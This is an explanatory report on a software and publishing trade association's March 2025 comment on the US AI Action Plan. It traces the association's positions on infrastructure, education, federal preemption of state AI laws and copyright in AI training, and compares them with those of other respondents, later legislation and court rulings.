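# The Software and Information Industry Association's March 2025 submission on the US AI Action Plan

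## The submission, its author and the request it answered

The Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA) is a US trade group whose members include both developers of artificial intelligence and publishers. In March 2025 it sent the Trump administration its recommendations for the AI Action Plan, the national AI strategy that the White House published four months later. SIIA was answering a request for information (RFI), a federal notice that invites public comment before officials write a policy. Its submission was one of more than 10,000 responses, none of which bound the government.

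### The request

President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", on 23 January 2025, three days after he revoked the Biden administration's main order on AI. The new order made it US policy to sustain the country's "global AI dominance" and called for an action plan within 180 days, according to the law firm Mintz's early survey of the comments, *Trump Administration Receives 8,755 Comments for AI Action Plan* (2025). The national security adviser, the President's chief science and technology aide, and the White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency led work on the plan.

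On 6 February, the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (2025) invited comments. The foundation published it on behalf of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The office that coordinates federal computing research, known as NITRD (short for Networking and Information Technology Research and Development), ran the process and collected the replies.

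OSTP asked which policy actions deserved the highest priority. It did not use a questionnaire but suggested some twenty topics, including chips, data centers, energy, open-source development, regulation, intellectual property, procurement, export controls, and education and workforce. Each person or institution could send one response of at most 15 pages by 15 March. Respondents also had to include a statement allowing the government to reuse their text in the plan "without attribution", which makes it much harder to trace any sentence of the finished plan to the person who first proposed it.

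Sources differ on the number of responses. Mintz reported 8,755 on 21 March, before the government had released any. When OSTP published the comments on 24 April, the White House (2025) put the total at over 10,000, and the official NITRD page lists 10,068. The lower number appears to come from the Federal Register's website. *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, cites that site for a count of more than 8,700 on 18 March.

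The two figures probably differ because comments arrived by different routes. The notice told people to use email or post, but some used the Federal Register's site instead, as the securities industry's trade association, SIFMA, did with its *Request for Information on the Development of an AI Action Plan* (2025). A tally taken from the site could have missed comments sent by email or post. This is an inference, since NITRD does not reconcile the two figures on its page. Late filing is an unlikely cause, because the comment period had closed three days before the lower count. NITRD also removed duplicate and non-responsive entries before posting, which would have narrowed the gap by reducing the official total.

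On 29 April, the office said in NITRD's *Request for Information on the Development of a 2025 National Artificial Intelligence...* (2025) that it would consider the comments again when it updated the government's AI research strategy.

### SIIA and its members

SIIA's *Policy Recommendations for the Trump Transitional Team* (2024), a December memo to the incoming administration, puts the association's membership at nearly 400 companies. SIIA's *2025 Policy Priorities* (2025), published in January, opens with the same figure but gives "over 400" on its closing page. The members include software and platform companies, developers of AI models, data analytics firms, academic and scientific publishers, education technology companies, and suppliers of financial information. In its May newsletter, SIIA (2025) named Amazon, Google and Meta as members. Its March newsletter (SIIA, 2025) announced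 that two education companies, the learning-game platform Kahoot! and the curriculum publisher Amplify, had joined shortly before the submission.

Paul Lekas, the senior vice president for global public policy, headed the policy team, and Bethany Abbate managed AI policy under SIIA's president, Chris Mohr. Lekas had earlier worked on AI and emerging technology for the US government, according to SIIA's website, *Advancing the information industry*. SIIA was on good terms with the new administration. In a December memo, it recalled working successfully with the first Trump administration, and in February it endorsed Michael Kratsios to run OSTP, which received its comments a few weeks later.

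In its January priorities, SIIA called itself the only association representing both the companies that develop and deploy AI and those that create the information it runs on. These two groups have little reason to disagree on many subjects, such as research funding or a better electricity grid. Their interests conflict over training data, which some members could sell and others could buy or, in the sellers' view, take without paying. On that subject, SIIA asked only for support of existing copyright law in the January document. A trade group with such a membership will tend to settle on positions broad enough for all its members to accept.

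SIIA's member companies could also file their own comments. Google did, so the limit of one response per institution did not stop a large firm's views from reaching OSTP twice, once under its own name and once through an association. Submissions that agree with one another are therefore not always independent.

### What SIIA sent

SIIA listed the submission among its March work in its April newsletter, but did not give the exact date or the length (SIIA, 2025). The terms of the notice imply that it was no more than 15 pages long and was filed by 15 March.

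Two accounts describe the submission's contents, but neither reproduces the text. SIIA's April newsletter lists the subjects covered but not the arguments, so it is good evidence of what the association wanted its members to notice. The other account is *The Forthcoming Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, in which the center-right think tank American Action Forum compared a number of responses. It paraphrases SIIA's views on infrastructure and international policy, so it can show how an outside reader understood the submission but not how SIIA phrased it. SIIA's January priorities and other newsletters show its positions on particular dates. They help explain what a heading probably meant, but they cannot prove that the submission contained a given request.

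According to the April newsletter, SIIA argued for "proactive federal policy" to maintain US leadership in AI, under five priorities: governance, global leadership, workforce and education, infrastructure, and federal AI adoption. Its January priorities suggest what it may have proposed under three of them. On governance, SIIA in January favored voluntary frameworks from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and a federal law to override state AI rules. Its international agenda combined diplomacy with narrow export controls, and it wanted agencies to buy and use more AI. Intellectual property is not among the five priorities, though OSTP had listed it as a topic and Mintz found commenters sharply divided over it.

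### Infrastructure

According to the American Action Forum, a think tank, SIIA "broadly" described infrastructure as essential to realizing AI's potential, and suggested spreading data centers across the country and maintaining an energy grid that can meet the technology sector's growing demand.

Google and OpenAI both went further than SIIA, calling for large-scale investment and energy reform. OpenAI presented the spending as a way for the United States to outpace China. Google focused more on the grid, which it warned could fall short of future demand, and proposed smarter power systems, upgraded transmission and greater efficiency. Google's comment gave officials more practical guidance on electricity than SIIA's, at least as American Action Forum describes the two comments.

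Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives that also responded, asked for faster approval of data center projects, shorter environmental reviews and early feedback to applicants on whether their paperwork was accurate. The data company Palantir used "infrastructure" to mean facilities for testing AI systems before agencies deploy them, and asked for investment in those facilities. Mintz quotes an unnamed technology company as saying that a possible lack of new energy supply was "the core constraint" on near-term expansion.

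Infrastructure seems to have been a fairly new subject for SIIA. Its January priorities included requests for federal research money, semiconductor funding and an AI program at the Department of Energy, but nothing on building data centers or strengthening the grid. In the March submission, infrastructure was one of five headings. In the meantime, OSTP had put data centers and energy near the top of its list of topics, which may fully explain the change.

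### Workforce and education

Here the evidence is thinner. SIIA's newsletter supplies the heading, and American Action Forum does not count workforce among the five themes it found running through the comments. The January priorities do have a full chapter on the subject, and it is mostly about schools. In it SIIA asked the federal government to:

- fund education technology through existing programs of the Every Student Succeeds Act, the main federal law on school funding;
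- bring educators and companies together to work out how AI can improve learning;
- pay for teachers' professional development;
- continue technical help for schools on student privacy and cybersecurity;
- keep E-Rate, the program that subsidizes school internet connections.

The chapter also supports having local school leaders offer internships, credentials and work experience, but it includes no program for retraining adults whose jobs AI might change. This emphasis on schools fits an association with many education technology members, who also gain customers from federal school funding.

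These requests soon conflicted with the administration's other plans. In March, the President ordered steps to dismantle the Department of Education, and SIIA issued a statement defending the department's role in research and innovation. In April, SIIA welcomed an executive order on AI in education and met officials from the department and the White House to discuss carrying it out. By July, the department was withholding nearly $6.8 billion in school funding, and Sara Kloek, SIIA's vice president for education policy, argued in an op-ed that the delay threatened the AI education order. The administration later released the money after pressure from members of both parties in Congress.

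### The Action Plan and SIIA's fifteen points

The White House published America's AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. In its July newsletter, SIIA (2025) describes the plan as a 28-page document with three pillars: accelerating innovation, building infrastructure, and leading in international diplomacy and security. It contains more than 90 directions to federal agencies. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the plan is not formally binding and that its "Recommended Policy Actions" are for agencies to consider. Alongside the plan, the President signed three executive orders, which do carry legal force within the government. They concern the export of complete American AI systems, faster federal permits for data centers, and the political neutrality of the language models that agencies buy.

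SIIA told its members that the plan recommended many actions the association "has long advocated for", and listed fifteen of them. Readers can check the claim of long advocacy against the January priorities, which were written six months before the plan.

| Action in the plan, as SIIA listed it | Counterpart in SIIA's January 2025 priorities |
|---|---|
| Public-private collaboration | Yes |
| Expanding the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers shared computing and data | Yes |
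| AI research and development | Yes |
| A larger role for NIST and measurement science | Yes |
| Keeping NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, with changes | Yes |
| A formal council of agencies' chief AI officers | In part: SIIA wanted to keep the officers |
| Open-source and open-weight AI | None |
| Data center permitting and energy | None |
| A center for sharing information on AI threats | In part: SIIA wanted more sharing of software vulnerabilities |
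| Strong cybersecurity | Yes |
| Workforce training and AI education | Yes, mainly for schools |
| National security evaluations led by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute | Yes, as voluntary testing |
| Work with allies and partners | Yes |
| Export controls to stop the diversion of chips | In part: SIIA wanted controls focused on chips and chipmaking equipment for China |
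| Diffusion of secure US technology | In part: SIIA objected to controls on AI diffusion |

SIIA's description of its own record holds up for most of the list. Nine of the fifteen items have a clear counterpart and four have a partial one. SIIA may have argued for the other two elsewhere, and according to American Action Forum the March submission covered data centers and the grid, but on this evidence neither was a long-standing SIIA position.

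It is unclear whether SIIA changed anything in the plan, and the newsletter does not say it did. Several of the fifteen actions keep or expand things that already existed, such as the research resource pilot and the NIST framework, and existing programs have many defenders. Others were common requests. IAPP's *AI in every home*, an analysis of the public comments, found that most commenters stressed the need for public-private collaboration, the first item on SIIA's list. Federal adoption of AI, one of SIIA's five priorities, was also the first recommendation from BSA (2025), a rival software association.

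Commenters would find it particularly hard to claim credit for the plan's data center provisions. IAPP concludes that the plan went further than commenters had suggested by promising easier permits, partly through cuts in environmental regulation, though Business Roundtable had asked for shorter reviews. The plan calls for new exclusions under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions. Marshall (2025), in *White House unveils sweeping AI action plan to remake grid*, reports that these exclusions would cover data center work that does not normally have a significant environmental effect. American Action Forum's summary of SIIA's submission includes nothing that specific.

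Many other groups also saw their own wishes in the plan. The Data Center Coalition was pleased that it incorporated "many of our policy recommendations", and Texas Association of Business' *Golden Age of Innovation* (2025) said, in almost the same words as SIIA, that the group had "long advocated" policies in line with it. They may all be right about the overlap without having caused it. SIIA's newsletter also reports that the White House's press release on the plan mentioned SIIA. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) collects praise from outside groups, so being included indicates that a group supported the plan but not that it helped write it.

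Better evidence of influence would be an unusual proposal that appeared first in SIIA's submission and then in the plan, or an official's account of where an idea came from. The fifteen points are too general for the first test, and they list only successes. Just below them, SIIA did record one gap, which was that the plan did not call for legislation. SIIA had wanted legislation in January to override the states' AI laws. The President spoke in favor of a federal approach after the plan's release.

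## Federal preemption of state AI laws

In January 2025, SIIA requested preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. State legislatures were then considering hundreds of AI bills, while Congress had passed no general AI law. The Action Plan could not have settled the question of preemption, whatever its wording.

### Why it takes an act of Congress

The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over conflicting state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly by writing a preemption clause into a statute. Courts can also find preemption without such a clause if a company cannot obey both laws, if the state law obstructs Congress's purpose, or if Congress has regulated a field so thoroughly that it implicitly excluded state regulation.

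Federal agencies can preempt state law through binding rules, but only within the powers that a statute gives them. In 2025 no statute gave any agency general authority over AI, so an agency could at most have displaced state laws that affected its own field. Neither the Action Plan nor NIST's voluntary guidance can displace state law, because neither is binding.

Congress can preempt state laws without replacing them. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars states from regulating airline prices, routes and services, and leaves those largely to the market. Preemption proposals can therefore differ widely, both in the state laws they would remove and in the federal rules, if any, that would replace them.

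### What SIIA wanted instead of state law

SIIA has supported preemption since at least 2023, when its *Summary of Blueprint for Government Oversight and Regulation of AI* (2023) recommended that "Federal law must preempt state law on AI oversight". In its December 2024 transition memo, SIIA (2024) asked for "federal policies" to preempt a patchwork of state AI regulations. In its January 2025 priorities, SIIA changed this to "federal policies and legislation". The change matters because only legislation could displace state AI laws broadly.

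SIIA probably raised preemption in its March submission, given what it had written in January, but two accounts of the submission do not confirm this. The summary in SIIA's April newsletter does not mention state laws. American Action Forum's comparison of the comments discusses preemption and names Business Roundtable and the think tank R Street as supporters, but not SIIA.

In its January priorities, SIIA called for sector-specific oversight, in which existing regulators deal with AI in the industries they already know. The 2023 summary had also opposed a new digital regulator and called for more money for existing agencies. The January priorities favored incentives for companies to adopt voluntary frameworks such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to finding and managing the risks of an AI system throughout its life. SIIA also wanted NIST to keep developing measurement science,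 meaning reliable ways to test what AI systems do.

SIIA supported testing of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on, as long as it stayed voluntary. The Commerce Department would be in charge, and SIIA asked it to clarify the roles of NIST, the AI Safety Institute and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. SIIA also asked for enough resources to keep the United States from "outsourcing testing and oversight to foreign governments".

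SIIA wanted some binding federal laws. Its January list included consumer privacy and children's online safety statutes, both with strong preemption of state law, and legislation to fill gaps on non-consensual intimate imagery. For AI in general, though, it mostly proposed replacing state rules with voluntary measures.

### The letter in defense of NIST

This model depends heavily on NIST, which was losing staff in early March 2025. The administration had just dismissed more than 70 probationary employees there, according to FedScoop's *NIST cuts would put US behind AI eightball*. On 10 March, SIIA led a coalition letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, copied to OSTP. i2Coalition's *Advancing American AI Leadership* (2025) contains the text.

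The coalition warned that "downsizing NIST or eliminating these initiatives" would damage the American AI industry's ability to lead globally. It presented NIST's AI work as President Trump's own, tracing it to his 2019 executive order and the plan for technical standards that followed. It accepted a shift toward a "security-focused approach" and asked the administration to build it around NIST's expertise in standards and research.

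Eight organizations signed the letter: SIIA, TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, the startup group Engine, the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, the Center for Data Innovation, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for AI Policy. American Action Forum notes that the Center for AI Policy wanted mandatory outside audits of the most advanced AI, whereas SIIA favored voluntary testing. Supporters of either approach could defend NIST, since technical standards are useful whether or not a law requires companies to follow them. The letter does not mention state laws, so it is not evidence that the signatories agreed on preemption.

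The letter also does not name NIST's AI Safety Institute. Americans for Responsible Innovation defended the institute in a separate letter, according to Axios' *Science and tech agency cuts spark industry pushback* (2025).

Industry had to defend NIST's work again in February 2026, when technology, banking, car and cable associations asked Lutnick to leave the agency's AI risk framework alone. The Action Plan had directed NIST to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. Businesses had spent time and money on it, and some lobbyists feared that officials would cut parts they considered "woke", according to Axios' *Industry urges Lutnick to keep AI risk framework* (2026).

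### What other industry respondents asked for

OpenAI, Google, Business Roundtable and the technology executives' network TechNet (2025) asked the administration for preemption of state AI laws. Three other groups were less direct. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) called for an inventory of existing laws, with new rules only where there were gaps. BSA left preemption out of its five main recommendations. In *Comment for the Record* (Hedger, 2025), NetChoice, an association of internet businesses, asked for preemption of state privacy laws only.

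| Respondent | State laws at issue | What federal policy would offer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rules on "frontier model security" | A voluntary partnership with the AI Safety Institute |
| Google | Rules on developing frontier models | A national framework focused on national security |
| TechNet | "Restrictive" AI rules, with a moratorium on laws about developing frontier models | National standards for testing, and shared information on threats |
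| Business Roundtable | The state "patchwork" on AI in general | A statute with consumer protections and certainty for business |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Conflicting rules, in American Action Forum's account | Clearer guidance on existing regulation |
| BSA | Differing rules from 50 states | One harmonized standard |
| Hedger, for NetChoice | Privacy laws | A federal privacy law, and existing law for AI |

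"Frontier" models are the most capable ones, which only a few companies can build. A federal law limited to them would leave most state AI legislation in place, including rules on how employers or landlords use algorithms. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Argues Case For AI-Friendly US Rules* quotes OpenAI's wording, which covers only frontier models. Google also emphasized frontier development, but SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes it as wanting to prevent a state patchwork "especially" in that area, which suggests it would have welcomed broader preemption.

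TechNet explicitly left room for state action on high-risk consumer applications where states found a clear gap in existing law. The moratorium it proposed would have lasted only until the country adopted national standards. Business Roundtable asked for wider preemption but said in the same sentence that the federal law should protect consumers. SIIA's January request was about as wide as Business Roundtable's but did not include a similar commitment to consumer protection.

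OpenAI offered the government the least in return. According to Fortune (2025), it wanted a voluntary arrangement rather than federal legislation. Companies would let the government test their models and would receive federal contracts and warnings of security threats. Fortune notes that OpenAI and most other leading developers had already volunteered for such testing under President Biden. OpenAI also wanted participants to be protected from state law, but a voluntary agreement with an agency cannot provide that protection unless Congress has authorized it.

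BSA shared the general complaint. *BSA Urges White House to Advocate for Streamlined Standards, International Engagement* (Mitchell, 2025) quotes BSA's view that different rules from every agency and all 50 states would be "confusing and inefficient". By January 2026, BSA had developed this view into a policy it called "Preempt With Precision" (BSA, 2026). Under this policy, Congress would override state laws only on issues where it could enact a strong national approach, and states would continue to legislate on consumer protection, fraud and the workplace.

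Anthropic seems not to have made preemption a priority. American Action Forum describes the company's comment as a call for national security testing and stricter chip controls, and does not mention state law. But in June 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote a *New York Times* essay opposing a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. He asked for a federal transparency standard for AI developers, which he said could then supersede state laws.

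### The gap that preemption could leave

Amodei would put the federal standard first, which answers the main objection to preemption. If Congress removes state protections before agreeing on its own, people may have neither for years. American Action Forum, in its analysis of the finished plan, reports critics' concerns that consumers could lose privacy and security protections and that Congress has been slow to pass comprehensive AI legislation. States would also lose the chance to try different approaches that others could copy. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, made a similar case to Congress in May 2025. They were defending their own powers, but they also handle many of the complaints.

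Industry groups replied that conflicting rules are costly in themselves. TechNet complained that state bills define AI differently and require different disclosures about how companies build their systems. Business Roundtable pointed to privacy, where companies already deal with separate laws in many states. Hedger added that startups suffer most from this patchwork because they must pay for the same specialized lawyers as large firms. In October 2025, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) extended the argument to small businesses that only use AI, saying that many of them could not afford to comply.

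The bill counts that these groups cite are weaker than their argument, because most bills never become law and a company has to comply only with those that do. TechNet counted nearly 700 state AI bills in 2024, and Business Roundtable more than 700 in the first months of 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) put the number pending at over 781 by the end of March.

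Hedger argued instead that the gap is smaller than critics suppose, because civil rights, consumer protection and defamation laws apply whether or not someone uses AI to break them. This is a good reply for familiar harms such as discrimination in lending. It is weaker for frontier safety, where no general federal statute required developers to publish their safety plans or report serious incidents. Some of the laws Hedger listed are also state laws, so the reply holds only if Congress leaves those in place.

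### From the moratorium to the White House framework

In the spring of 2025, Congress came close to preempting state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules. House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into their budget bill, which the House passed. Alliance for the Future (2025), which supported the moratorium, told senators that it would pause new AI-specific laws and preserve older, technology-neutral protections. This understated its reach, because the House text would also have stopped states from enforcing many AI laws they already had. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce backed the moratorium in June, arguing that it would give the federal government time to pass its own framework (MLex, *US Chamber of Commerce backs plan for 10-year state AI law moratorium*, 2025).

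Senators rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. An attempt to add preemption to the annual defense bill failed later in the year.

The Action Plan, released three weeks after the Senate vote, addressed state AI laws through federal funding, so a state that could do without the money could keep its law. According to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, the plan says agencies should not direct AI money to states with "burdensome AI regulations" but should not interfere with "prudent laws" either. It defines neither term. SIIA told its members that agencies would consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary grants.

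Meanwhile, SIIA was opposing individual state bills. In March it testified against a California bill on children's use of AI, citing in part the burden on schools. In July it asked New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, to veto the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which sets safety duties for developers of frontier models. SIIA called the bill well-intentioned but said its "broad and prescriptive requirements" would slow innovation and could drive AI development out of the state. Hochul signed an amended version in December.

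SIIA issued its own legislative roadmap that month. On 11 December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to identify the most onerous ones, and put some states' broadband funding at risk. The order did not itself preempt any state law, because judges would have to decide whether a challenged law was invalid. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) praised the order but said Congress still had to act to make a national policy permanent.

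The President had also asked his advisers for a legislative proposal, which the White House released on 20 March 2026. Its central request, quoted in Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026), was that Congress preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". CFO Dive reports that the administration wanted to rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards rather than create a new AI regulator. SIIA had described a very similar model in January 2025, although several other groups had asked for much the same.

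The framework was only four pages long and left Congress to work out which burdens were undue. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* criticizes it as "thin on details". *Trump’s federal AI policy framework aims to undercut state laws* (2026) identifies Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, as one of the administration's main allies in turning it into law. Blackburn had sponsored the amendment that removed the moratorium in 2025, so her support suggests that some opponents had objected to the terms of that measure more than to preemption itself.

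By December 2026 Congress had still not preempted the main state laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53 has been in force since January. New York has opened registration for developers under the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Both states require large developers to publish safety frameworks, but California gives them 15 days to report a serious incident, while New York gives them 72 hours. A similar Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

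Despite these differences, a large company can meet all three sets of rules by following the strictest. In March 2025, OpenAI asked for relief from state rules in return for voluntary cooperation. It has since argued that Congress could more easily create a single national system for frontier safety by incorporating the approaches of states whose laws are already similar, with the federal government leading the testing of the most advanced models.

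## Copyright and AI training

Developers train a language model by copying large amounts of text into a dataset and adjusting the model until it predicts that text well. Much of this text is under copyright, and copying it normally requires the owner's permission. Many developers say they can train without permission under fair use, the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed uses of copyrighted works, but many authors and publishers disagree.

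Judges decide fair use case by case and weigh four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is "transformative", meaning that it does something new with the work;
- the nature of the work;
- how much of it the user copied;
- the effect on the work's market or value.

Developers rely mostly on the first factor, because a model extracts patterns from a book and does not offer the book to readers. Rights holders rely mostly on the fourth, because they say that AI companies use their work to generate content that competes with it.

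AI developers lost an important case in February 2025, while OSTP was collecting comments. The US District Court for the District of Delaware rejected the fair use defense of ROSS Intelligence, a startup that had trained a legal search engine on material from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database.

### SIIA's record on copyright

It is unclear whether SIIA raised copyright in its March 2025 submission. Neither its own summary nor American Action Forum's comparison includes an SIIA position on the subject. SIIA's account of its March intellectual property work, published in the same April newsletter as the summary, covers foreign piracy and digital replicas of people but does not mention AI training.

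SIIA had explained in 2023 why the subject was difficult for an association with both AI developers and publishers among its members. In SIIA's *Comments of the Software & Information Industry Association* (2023), written for the US Copyright Office, it said that its members might disagree about how courts should decide individual cases. They did agree that legislation was premature, and SIIA kept to points on which it had a consensus:

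- Works do not lose copyright protection by appearing on the internet.
- Developers should respect an owner's limits on the use of a work for generative AI.
- The government should encourage licensing, which lowers the risk of lawsuits and gives developers better data. Many SIIA members already licensed their works for training.
- The United States should be wary of a broad exemption for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, like the one Singapore adopted.
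- Copyright law should not impose special disclosure duties on AI developers.

The first four points favor publishers, and the last favors developers. SIIA expressed no opinion on whether training itself infringes copyright, and said the courts would determine whether developers need consent. But it compared companies that sell copies of other people's works as training data to a copy shop, which cannot rely on its customers' right to make copies for their own study. It said a finding of fair use for such companies would be "extremely troubling".

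SIIA's later statements were more general. In its January 2025 priorities, SIIA called existing copyright law "well equipped to handle challenges posed by emerging technologies". Developers who assume existing law permits training can agree with this, as can publishers who assume it requires a license.

SIIA has sometimes revised its views at its members' request. In November 2024 it wrote to the Copyright Office because some members wanted a more refined position on whether AI-assisted works, especially computer code, are original enough for copyright, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Registration of Computer Software* (2024). That question is about what people make with AI and has no direct bearing on training.

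In July 2025, SIIA joined a letter opposing California's AB 412, a bill that would require AI developers to document the copyrighted works they use in training and answer owners who ask about them. SIIA did not give its reasons in the newsletter, but its opposition is consistent with its 2023 argument that copyright owners could already get the evidence they needed through the ordinary exchange of documents in a lawsuit. On this issue SIIA sided with developers, although many publishers wanted more transparency. It was also opposing other state technology bills at the time, so the letter is weak evidence of its views on fair use.

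SIIA's October 2025 comments to OSTP on regulatory reform are harder to interpret. SIIA called for "pro-innovation" intellectual property policies, which sounds closer to the developers' position. But in 2023 it had argued that cooperation between content owners and developers, including licensing, would itself encourage innovation. Its summary of the comments for members emphasized a cohesive federal approach and left out copyright. In October SIIA also held a members' meeting on using publicly sourced information to train AI, and said the discussion would inform future policy work.

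Chamber of Progress, an advocacy group backed by large technology companies, was much more specific in its comment to OSTP that month. According to Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Group Urges Trump to Intervene in AI Copyright Suits* (2025), the group wanted the President to order the Justice and Commerce departments to oppose large class actions over AI training and to argue against "heavily compounded" damages. Copyright law allows a fixed range of damages for each infringed work, so a class action covering hundreds of thousands of books can threaten even a very large company.

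### What other respondents asked for in March

The Verge (2025) reported that OpenAI told the administration that applying fair use to AI was "a matter of national security". OpenAI argued that the United States needed fair use to keep its lead over China, whose developers could train on the same works regardless of what American courts decided. Google also asked for rules that let developers train on copyrighted material, and warned that developers might otherwise face long and unpredictable negotiations with rights holders.

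Publishers replied that copyright is an American strength. The Association of American Publishers urged the administration to encourage licensing and to reject "bloated fair use arguments" that would enrich technology companies at the expense of authors and publishers. It also wanted officials to condemn training on pirated books and to work with Congress on transparency requirements, according to Publishers Weekly. The News/Media Alliance (2025), which represents over 2,200 publishers, and the Copyright Alliance (2025) also favored licensing and opposed new exceptions to copyright.

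OpenAI's argument about China is easier to make to Congress than to a judge because it concerns the consequences of requiring permission, while the fair use factors mainly concern what the user did with the work and how that affects its owner. Publishers have to show that developers could license as much training data as they need. SIIA's 2023 comments partly support the publishers' case by showing that a market for licenses already existed, but they don't show that it could cover most of the text on the internet.

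That market also makes it unclear whether a lost training fee should count as market harm, because a publisher whose work developers take for free was entitled to a fee only if training is not fair use. In the ROSS case, the Delaware judge counted harm to a potential market for training data, but two California judges later declined to count lost fees of this kind.

Some respondents outside the technology industry agreed with the developers. The Library Copyright Alliance, in *LCA Comments on Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), said courts should treat the "ingestion" of content by AI systems as fair use. It also opposed enforcing license terms that take away fair use rights, whereas SIIA had said in 2023 that developers should respect owners' restrictions. Authors Alliance (2025), a group for authors who want to share their work widely, called training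 "a quintessential fair use". It also criticized a provision of copyright law that restricts removing information such as an author's name from a work, which plaintiffs often cite when they sue AI companies.

Like SIIA, the coalition AI Progress defended current law. Its members include Amazon, Google and Meta, which also belong to SIIA, as well as Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. AI Progress' *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) emphasized "the essential role of existing United States copyright law". MLex's *CCIA, other AI advocates say training models transform original works* (2026) reports that in April 2026, AI Progress, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association told a federal court that training is fair use. The three groups, which did not include SIIA, were supporting Anthropic against a group of music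 publishers, and described training as "intermediate, non-expressive copying".

### The first rulings on generative AI

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled in copyright cases over the training of language models. Both found for the developer on training itself, but for different reasons.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on the authors' books was highly transformative and therefore fair use, but that fair use did not excuse Anthropic's storage of pirated books. Anthropic later settled the case for $1.5 billion. The ruling gave developers a strong precedent on training but made it very risky to get books from pirate sites.

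In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria was more sympathetic to the authors' general position. He thought a model could harm them by flooding the market with competing books, even if it never reproduced a passage of theirs. Meta won because the authors had presented too little evidence of this harm, known as market dilution. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) stresses that each decision depended on the evidence in its own case, so authors with better evidence of dilution could still win.

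### The administration takes the developers' side

The White House avoided the dispute in the Action Plan, released a month later. IAPP says the plan "sidestepped direct copyright concerns", and none of the fifteen points that SIIA welcomed in it deals with copyright. In his speech at the launch, however, President Trump said AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article or book that their systems learn from. The speech had no legal effect, but it showed that he favored the AI companies.

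In its March 2026 legislative framework, the White House said it believed that training on copyrighted material was legal, but it acknowledged that others disagreed and said it wanted the courts to settle the matter. It also suggested that Congress consider letting rights holders negotiate collectively with AI companies without breaking antitrust law, while leaving open whether developers need a license. SIIA had taken a fairly similar position in 2023, when it also wanted to leave liability to the courts and encourage voluntary licensing. Unlike the White House, it did not say which outcome it expected.

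On 1 September 2026, the administration filed the Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) in the New York litigation against OpenAI, which combines lawsuits by *The New York Times*, other newspapers, authors and publishers. This appears to be the first time the government has taken a position in the AI training cases, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026).

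The department's position differs sharply from that of the Copyright Office, which is part of the Library of Congress. The office released a draft report on AI training in May 2025 under its director, Shira Perlmutter. The administration tried to remove her soon afterwards, but in June 2026 the Supreme Court left her in place while she challenges her removal. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler compares the two documents.

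| Question | Copyright Office, May 2025 | Justice Department, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is training fair use? | It depends on the facts | Yes, when considered apart from what the model produces |
| Does it matter where the copies came from? | Yes: pirated sources count against a developer | Courts should treat this as a separate issue |
| Is competition from AI-written works a harm? | It can be | Only if they closely resemble protected works or substitute for them |
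| What role should licensing have? | Courts should consider whether licenses are available | Companies or Congress should arrange it, and courts should not require it |

The department also called Judge Chhabria's reasoning on market dilution "deeply flawed", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026). It warned that compulsory licensing would slow American AI, help foreign competitors, and favor the few companies that could afford to pay. The last point is a serious concern for startups, though the companies that would save the most from free training data include some of the world's largest.

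Neither document binds a judge. If the New York court accepts the department's approach, publishers could still sue over pirated copies or over outputs that reproduce their articles, but challenging training alone would be very difficult.

### The first ruling from an appeals court

On 29 September, four weeks after the government's filing, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld Thomson Reuters' victory over ROSS. The ruling was the first by a US appeals court on fair use in AI training, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

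ROSS had hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos. Each contained a legal question and several passages from judicial opinions, labeled by how well they answered it. The contractor's staff wrote the questions by copying thousands of Westlaw headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors add to court opinions. ROSS trained its search engine on the memos and advertised it as an alternative to Westlaw. The lower court found that no reasonable jury could deny that 2,243 of the headnotes were the source of questions in the memos.

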